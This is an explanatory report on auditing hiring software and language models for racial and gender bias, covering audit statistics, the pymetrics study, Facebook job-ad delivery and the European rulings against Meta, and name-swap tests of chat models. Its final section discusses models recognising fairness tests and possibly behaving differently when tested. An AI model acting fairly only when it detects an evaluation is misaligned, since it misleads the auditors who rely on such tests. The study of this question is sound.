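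These experiments test how a platform treats viewers. To test how it treats authors, auditors can publish paired posts from accounts that differ only in the apparent gender or race of the owner, and compare how many people see them. Because a platform may suppress exact duplicates, a safer method is to write several comparable posts and assign them to the accounts at random. Even then, a gap in views may arise because the ranking system favours one author, or because readers respond more warmly to one author and the system reacts to their clicks. An outsider who sees only the view counts cannot tell which explanation is correct.

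Test accounts may also be poor substitutes for people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits. Data the researchers obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that the recommender might have ignored some of their accounts' deliberate actions. Following a creator through the website seemed to have no effect even for ordinary accounts. An audit that relied on such actions could conclude that they don't influence recommendations, when in fact the platform never registered them.

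### Looking inside the model

An auditor with enough access can examine the scores behind a system's decisions. Scores reveal small shifts that leave most yes-or-no answers unchanged, so Morla and colleagues ask for a score as well as a decision.

Access to the system also makes it possible to rerun old applicant data. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran data from 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Only 939 applicants got results because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

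An auditor can look deeper by examining a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The auditor gives the model many texts that differ in, for example, the gender of the person described, and looks for a pattern in the activations that matches this difference. To test whether the model uses the pattern when choosing which candidates to advance, the auditor cancels it out in the activations as the model runs and checks whether the decisions change. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses this technique for race and gender.

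Interpreting such a pattern is harder than finding it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) lists words linked to parts of a model that respond to Black identity, including "Mississippi", "Jamaica", "Memphis" and "Jazz". Cancelling such a pattern might also remove ordinary information about places and music, and that alone could change a decision. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't give to outsiders, and it doesn't estimate how many real applicants are affected.

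### What makes a null result credible

An audit that finds no bias may have examined a fair system or may have been too weak to detect any. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) faced this question in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when they tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found no gap that survived correction for multiple tests.

Auditors can test their method by planting a bias of known size in the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 in their triage rankings, and their method estimated them at 0.48 and 0.19 respectively. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, but with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.22, so the result could not rule out zero disparity. The method was reliable only for the larger biases, but the smallest was closer to the size under dispute.

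A sound audit also states the smallest effect it could reliably detect. By convention, this is the gap the audit would have an 80% chance of finding, which is about 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance gap). In the example with 1,000 men and 800 women, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.9 points or more. With 100 men and 50 women, the figure is about 22 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mean very little. Morla and colleagues had 12 or 24 matched sets of files for each test and estimate they would need about 50 to detect a moderate effect reliably.

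To claim that a gap is absent, an auditor must show that the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran set that threshold at 0.067 places, which is how much lower models had ranked one minority group in an earlier study of charitable aid. After enlarging their hiring sample, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 places there.

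Language models add another source of error because they can give different answers to the same question. Morla and colleagues submitted identical files repeatedly and found that one model returned the same score only about 35% of the time. An auditor has to measure this noise before attributing any difference to a name, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. In an early draft, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But six random numbers tend to be more spread out than two. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the expected ratio is 2.25 even without bias, so chance accounts for nearly all of the ratio they found.

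They now also use a test that avoids this problem. A computer shuffles the group labels within each matched set 10,000 times and counts how often the gap between group averages is at least as large as in the real data. If that happens often, the labels probably don't matter.

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more false alarms she should expect. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair system would produce about two false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so Gao and colleagues, who tested 14 models for racial bias, used a threshold of 0.36% for each. A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports as significant.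 When Bommasani and colleagues applied it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law enforcement, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

How an auditor counts the tests also affects the result. In the study by Morla and colleagues, three, four or six findings survive correction for multiple testing, depending on the method and on which tests they count together. They report all three figures and disclose that they changed their plan after seeing that the original would count some evidence twice. Readers can't tell how many analyses auditors tried unless the auditors fix a plan in advance and report departures from it.

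Statistical correction can't fix an audit that presents the groups under different conditions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. Auditors therefore rotate the order so that each group appears equally often in each position.

The same researchers nearly missed a subtler fault in their audit. One rewording of their instructions seemed to make the models rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had paired Black-sounding names with weaker applications more often than white-sounding names. When the researchers compared similar applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

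### How long a result lasts

Companies change their models, sometimes without changing the name, so an audit result can go out of date. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four language models in September 2025 by asking them to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still available under the same name, and Facchini sent it the same prompts. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its earlier size.

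Facchini can't say what caused the change, partly because the first round of tests did not record which version of the model was tested. Auditors should log the exact version and date with every response, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. That is difficult for an employer who rents a model, because providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring one.

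## What has been found in hiring software in real use?

The largest study of hiring software in real use is Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests. It covers 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions from 2018 to 2022. Harver now owns the platform, as General reported in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (2026), and the results may not describe what Harver sells today. They also may not apply to vendors that screen résumés instead of using games, or to Workday, which applicants are suing over its screening tools.

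### Results for each position

When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. But they found adverse impact, mainly against Black and Asian applicants, when they analyzed each position separately.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
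|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because the positions with adverse impact drew about 490 applications each from Black candidates, more than twice the average for the positions tested. This pattern is probably partly statistical, since similar gaps in positions with fewer applications may have gone undetected.

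If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced, or 29 for every 100 they submitted. For Asian applicants, another 29,320 would have advanced, or 25 for every 100. Asian applicants lost more recommendations in total because they submitted about five times as many applications.

The researchers compared each group with the group that did best in that position. Because the best of several groups does well partly by luck, this comparison can exaggerate gaps. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the results, since the researchers used the same method for white applicants and found adverse impact against them in only 4 of 877 positions.

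Gender made much less difference. The software recommended 55.1% of women's applications and 55.7% of men's, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by type of work, occurring in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions, though more than half of the positions tested had no occupation code.

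About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The totals are therefore probably too low. The percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask may differ from those that refused.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the authors' summary of the paper, is less precise than the paper in two places. It says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but in the paper these are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are 30.7% and 18.5%. The summary also says that hiring tools "increase racial bias", but the study cannot show an increase because it has no human baseline.

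### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.62 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.96 |

Job A fails the four-fifths rule because too few Black applicants pass, and job B because too few white applicants do. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But when an auditor combines the two jobs' results, the gaps nearly cancel out and the vendor passes easily.

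At pymetrics, the gaps mostly did not cancel out in this way. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 82 positions, and against white applicants in only four. The problem was hidden mainly because three quarters of Black applications went to positions where the test found no adverse impact, which diluted the gaps elsewhere.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the software passes 80% of applicants of either race for job C and 40% for job D. Of 100 white applicants, 80 apply for C and 20 for D, and of 100 Black applicants, 20 apply for C and 80 for D. Then 72 white applicants and 48 Black applicants pass. The pooled ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule, even though the software passes both groups at the same rate within each job. So a vendor that fails a pooled audit may have a fair complaint too.

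Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before an employer used it. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that their training included constraints against adverse impact. The company's own researchers had also published an analysis of selection rates that found nothing to prompt scrutiny under US law, but the analysis pooled all the applications.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot say why the precautions fell short. One reason may be that a job's applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

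Official guidance supports both ways of counting. Federal guidelines from 1978 assess adverse impact job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that an analysis pooled across employers is an improper reading of them, "or at minimum an incomplete" one. They give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could look perfectly balanced in total. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, by contrast, allow a vendor to give an auditor past data from several employers, and the worked example in the rules appears to merge all of it before calculating the ratios.

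The job-by-job reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a Black applicant whom the software rejects for a finance job gains nothing when it recommends another Black applicant for a warehouse job. Pooling the data is still useful, because a slight bias across all positions may be too small to detect in any one of them. An auditor with the records can easily report both results.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

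Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the software repeatedly turned the same people away. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one position through pymetrics, but more than half a million applied for several. Of those who applied for four, 10% were not recommended for any, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people.

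To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated what would happen if each result were independent of the others. A rough version of the calculation uses the overall rejection rate of 41.8%:

four rejections out of four = 0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

ten rejections out of ten = 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.016%, or about one person in 6,000

The researchers used each position's own rejection rate to calculate how many people would be rejected from every position they applied to if the decisions were independent. For every number of applications they examined, the actual number of people rejected from all of them was higher.

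Two features of the system help to explain this. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application in that time, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Also, 42 of its models served more than one company, and an applicant who failed one of these models at one company would fail it at any other company that used it. However, few applicants were scored by the same model twice, so most of the excess must come from different models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

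Results would also be correlated if some applicants were weaker than others, no matter who judged them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 large US companies, where the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants often differ greatly in strength. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the finding of adverse impact.

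Applying for more jobs lowers the risk of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers reran past applicants' data through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, they limited people to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them. Under that limit, someone would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the results were independent.

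### Do shared algorithms harm applicants?

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued in earlier work that an algorithm shared by many employers can shut some people out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla apply to two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same ranking, the first hires Anna and the second hires Ben, even though the first turned him down. If the firms use different rankings, they still hire two people and leave one without a job. On this view, sharing an algorithm can change who goes without work but not how many do.

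The critics can answer that it matters most who goes without, since a shared algorithm might exclude an entire racial group. Hedden and Raghavan think this depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion, while a mixture might let some of its members through. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. They add that discrimination is easier to detect and remove in a single algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

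A related worry is that a shared algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because any decent algorithm would change its rankings as people gained qualifications and experience. They take more seriously the objection that employers may make better hires overall with a variety of algorithms, because several independent algorithms contain more information about candidates than one does. They think combining the algorithms into one joint score could preserve that advantage, but are unsure whether this is practical.

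The two sides are partly measuring different things, because Hedden and Raghavan's argument concerns jobs and the pymetrics data concern recommendations. The number of people who get at least one recommendation is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a recommendation usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job. If they are right, getting no recommendations does serious harm only if it keeps particular people out of work for longer, and neither side has data on who eventually found a job. The adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants is a problem either way, because a fixed number of jobs can still go disproportionately to one group.

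### Who sees a job advert

Selection can begin before anyone applies, because people can't apply for jobs they never hear about. When Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. It considers both the bids and how likely it estimates the user is to respond, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. A job advert aimed at both men and women may therefore be shown mostly to one or the other.

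In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook. They ran five versions of each advert with different pictures, all with the same target audience, bidding strategy and 24-hour period. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

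Competition between advertisers can also skew an advert's audience. In a separate test, identical adverts reached an audience that was over 55% male on low budgets and under 45% male on high budgets, apparently because women cost more to reach. Competition cannot explain the differences between the job adverts' audiences, because those adverts all faced the same competition at the same time.

The researchers also tested whether Facebook was only reacting to users' clicks. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all US users, the audience for the masculine pictures was still about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones. Since users could not see any difference, Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the pictures itself and predicted who would be interested.

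A platform could defend such results by arguing that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different gender mixes. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The others were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The two jobs in each pair required much the same qualifications, so a fair system should have shown both adverts to about the same mix of people.

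On Facebook, the advert for the company with more women reached a larger share of women in all nine trials, three for each pair. On LinkedIn, eight of nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a barely significant one in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the researchers had to infer gender from users' counties, and LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 43% of views in the trials for which the researchers published a breakdown.

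The researchers first asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, which might itself favour one gender. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each pair. Advertisers' goals therefore explain only part of the skew.

### Meta's changes and the European rulings

Facebook's owner, Meta, has since changed how it delivers some adverts in the United States. In 2022 it settled a US Department of Justice case over housing adverts by agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. According to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Meta introduced the system for housing adverts in 2023 and later for employment and credit. It compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it. If men make up half of the eligible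 audience but receive only 40% of the views, the system adjusts the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf to bring the two figures closer.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical adverts with and without Meta's system for reducing skew. The system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement permits this because it measures the balance of views, not the number of people reached. Meta could comply by showing an advert to fewer men and no more women, which would not help anyone looking for work. The researchers also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the extra cost results from how Meta chose to reduce the skew.

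The campaign group Global Witness tested job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries and found that the adverts' audiences often followed gender stereotypes. It complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, together with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. On 18 February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender.

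The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta without needing to see how its algorithm worked. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute held that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

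CNN's report on the ruling repeated a 2023 statement by Meta: "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) adds that Meta restricts advertisers' targeting in more than 40 European countries and territories. The complaint was about who Meta's own system shows the adverts to after the advertiser has made its choices, so these limits on advertisers do not answer it.

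The French equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to say how, according to a fuller version of the story on LexisNexis. A Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." It is unclear whether Meta has since changed how it delivers job adverts in Europe.

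## Which applicants do language models favour?

An employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. Researchers have studied whom these models favour mainly through correspondence audits, using invented or anonymised résumés. The first models they tested mostly preferred white-sounding names, and sometimes men's names. Models released since 2024 more often prefer women's names, and some prefer Black-sounding ones, usually by small margins. Several of the newest models show no measurable preference, and the same model can favour different groups depending on the decision.

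### Early tests

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, which was free to use through ChatGPT. The researchers prepared one résumé for each of ten occupations, from cashier to chief executive, and put 32 different names on each, four for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. In separate requests, they asked the model to rate the résumé, estimate how likely it would be to interview the candidate, and estimate how likely it would be to hire them, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They repeated every request 50 times and collected 48,000 scores.

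The model rated résumés with white-sounding names highest, by 1.14 points over Asian names, 0.91 over Black names and 0.75 over Hispanic names. Race made no significant difference when the model was asked about an interview or a job offer. Women scored 0.28 points below men on the interview question, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

GPT-3.5 produced stronger stereotypes when its task was more open-ended. When told to write a résumé from only a name, it gave women about 16 months less experience than men. Of the 80 résumés it wrote for Asian names, 15 included study or work in Asia, while none of the résumés for Black or white names included study or work outside the US. An audit that only has a model score résumés may therefore miss much of what the model associates with a name.

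In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested a different kind of model, which matches texts instead of answering questions. It turns each document into a list of numbers, and a program ranks résumés by how closely their numbers resemble those of the job description. The study used three such models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on the résumés and selected the 10% that best matched each job description. For every combination of model and occupation, they tested whether any group was overrepresented among the selected résumés.

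The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

The 85.1% is the share of tests in which the models favoured white names by a statistically significant margin, however small. It does not mean that the models selected 85% of white applicants, or that white applicants were anywhere near ten times as likely to be selected as Black applicants. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the models handle rare names. That would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but the remedy might be different.

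### Women ahead, Black men behind

A much larger experiment on chat models found a more complicated pattern. The researchers summarise it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them from 0 to 100.

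All five models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. An audit that compared applicants only by race would have missed most of these differences. If the four groups were equal in size, Black women's high scores would nearly offset Black men's low scores, and Black applicants would average only about 0.07 points below white applicants.

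Gaps this small matter only for applicants near a cutoff. The researchers considered an employer who advances everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Under GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The largest gap, between Black men and Black women, would give an impact ratio of roughly 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule.

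The researchers suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias overcompensated for some biases and introduced others. The experiment could not test this because it covered only the finished models.

### The reversal after 2023

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the preferences changed over time, because they gave the same task to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered yes or no for 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed in the race suggested by the name. For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table gives callback gaps in percentage points for six models. A positive number means the model favoured white-sounding names or men's names.

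| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, and the only one that significantly favoured white-sounding names or men. Its racial gap was close to the 2.1-point gap researchers found among large US employers. All 13 later models leaned towards Black-sounding names. The gap was statistically significant for nine, and for seven after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points, followed by GLM-5.1 at 1.60. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender significantly favoured women, and nine still did after correction.

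Most of these gaps are small. Even the largest, Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8 points in favour of women, would fail the four-fifths rule only if the model advanced fewer than 29% of women.

A model can also have a large average gap and still behave erratically from pair to pair. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 15% of pairs. The published figures imply that it chose the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white-sounding name in about 1,460. An applicant with a Black-sounding name could easily lose out to an otherwise identical applicant with a white-sounding name, even though the model favoured Black-sounding names on average.

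Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training. They point to OpenAI's models, where the racial gap went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and then to about zero in GPT-5.4-mini. They interpret this as developers overcorrecting at first and later correcting more accurately.

They inferred this from the pattern and did not test it. The models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in post-training. For instance, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, which had almost disappeared four months later in Llama-3.3-70B, but the later model is also almost nine times as large. The comparison of ten models before and after post-training supports the inference only in part, because those models did not favour white applicants before post-training.

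Gao and colleagues also found that models which favour Black-sounding names tend to favour women, and suggest that one mechanism may cause both preferences. The link looks weak, because the model with the strongest preference for women had no clear racial gap.

Another weakness is that only one model represents the period before 2024, which matters more for gender than for race. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points when it answered yes or no here, but it gave women higher scores in the experiment with 361,000 résumés. The two teams used different résumés and questions, and may have used different versions of the model. This is too little evidence to conclude that language models in general favoured men until 2024.

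### Preferences outside the US

Most of this research uses American names and jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired 12 men's and 12 women's first names with the same surname, Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored each candidate for a job as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse at a fictional company.

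Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, equivalent to an extra point for about one woman in six. They scored higher in all four jobs. Women also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, whereas a model that had absorbed the habits of male-dominated Japanese firms would probably have scored men higher.

In the Japanese experiment, four of the five models showed a significant preference, and GPT-4o's was the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women there, though it showed no gender gap in the American yes-or-no experiment. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women in the American experiment, but its preference in the Japanese one was too weak to distinguish from zero. A model's result in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

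Hoffstedde and colleagues made the Japanese résumés by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert American ones, so the candidates had American careers in a Japanese format. The same model was also one of the five judges. Neither problem should create a gap between men and women, because the same résumés carried both men's and women's names. But the experiment provides little evidence of how models treat real Japanese applicants, and it included no models from Japanese developers.

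### Hired more often, paid less

Whether a model favours men or women can depend on the question, even when the résumés stay the same. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models three separate questions about 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The work comes from a 2024 thesis, so it covers old models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

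Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and nearly all of them rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less money on average. With all industries combined, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in November 2026 with far more data. They had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate for men's versions was higher than for women's, by $756 to $2,715 a year (0.98% to 2.82%). The senior role did not consistently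 narrow the gap.

Differences in wording between the versions explain part of this gap. When the wording was otherwise identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate by about $900 to $1,200 in three of the four models that could be retested in the role of an ordinary recruiter. In the senior role, only one of the four showed a detectable effect.

Differences between racial groups were less consistent. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different estimates in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, while Llama did so in none. On average, Asian versions ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest. But in a separate check, the models identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell, so this ranking may have little to do with the race the models inferred.

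Keita and colleagues note that their results need not conflict with experiments in which models favour women for interviews, because a salary estimate is a different output. They did not test why the two differ. One possible explanation is that salary estimates are predictions of what employers pay, and American women earn less than men on average, whereas interview recommendations are closer to judgements about what an employer ought to do. An employer who uses a model for both tasks could interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

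All five models in this experiment were fairly old, and GPT-3.5 has since been retired. The findings are a reason to specify the outcome when describing models as "favouring women", but they don't establish that current models have the same pay gap.

### Does the form of the question explain the disagreement?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether studies had reached conflicting results because they used different formats. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when ranking requests side by side. If that pattern were general, it might explain why many studies disagree.

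Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed the same applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates. The experiment used 40,726 requests. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or medical triage, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

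In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the overall shortlisting rate was 56%, and the gap between Black- and white-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, small enough to be chance. In the ratings, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a slight hint of the preference seen in other recent models and about half the gap in the charity study. This difference would have been just significant as a single test, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

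These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier yes-or-no experiment, in which seven models clearly favoured Black-sounding names. The two experiments had one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error rules out an average gap that large across their five models, though Qwen alone might still have one. Both experiments asked for a yes or no, so the format can't explain the difference, but the other models or the applications might.

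Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that the applications used affect the results. When they reran the original charity appeals on their five models, the two estimates were in the same directions as in the earlier study, but neither was precise enough to rule out chance.

Their experiment has other limits. The researchers used only 12 base applications in each field and signalled race and gender only through names, without checking whether every model picked up the signal. They used short prompts and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They also allowed ties in the rankings, while earlier experiments had forced the models to put identical candidates in order. That forced choice could explain part of the reversal in the charity study.

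Prompts in real use are usually longer. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which adding realistic context produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), however, describes attempts to provoke bias in three current models by using weaker candidates, more casual prompts and the language of "culture fit". Gaps by race and gender remained very small, except that the one open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The disagreement has therefore narrowed, but finding little bias with a short prompt is still weak evidence that a longer prompt would give the same result.

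### The order of the résumés

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that position mattered more.

Another paper from November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), found the opposite advantage, for résumés shown later. The researchers gave four open-weight models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four models chose the stronger candidate significantly more often when that résumé came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. When the models chose from four résumés, they were most likely to pick the strongest if it came last.

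The two experiments used different models and tasks, so each result may hold in its own setting. An employer who submits each batch once can't rotate the order of applicants as an auditor can. If the batch is in alphabetical order, the models could consistently disadvantage people with surnames at one end of the alphabet. Because surnames vary by ethnicity, this could produce a gap between ethnic groups even if the model ignores ethnicity.

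### Models that recognise a test

A null result would be less reassuring if models behaved well only because they knew they were being tested. To examine this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request had listed four identical applications under names from different racial groups, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 100% of the time when choosing from a list of answers and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

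The models also ranked all four candidates equally in every one of these lists. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those lists bias tests just as often. The ties therefore don't show that the models recognised a test and suppressed a bias. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for identical candidates. This kind of test cannot distinguish a fair model from one that ranks candidates equally only because it recognises a test.

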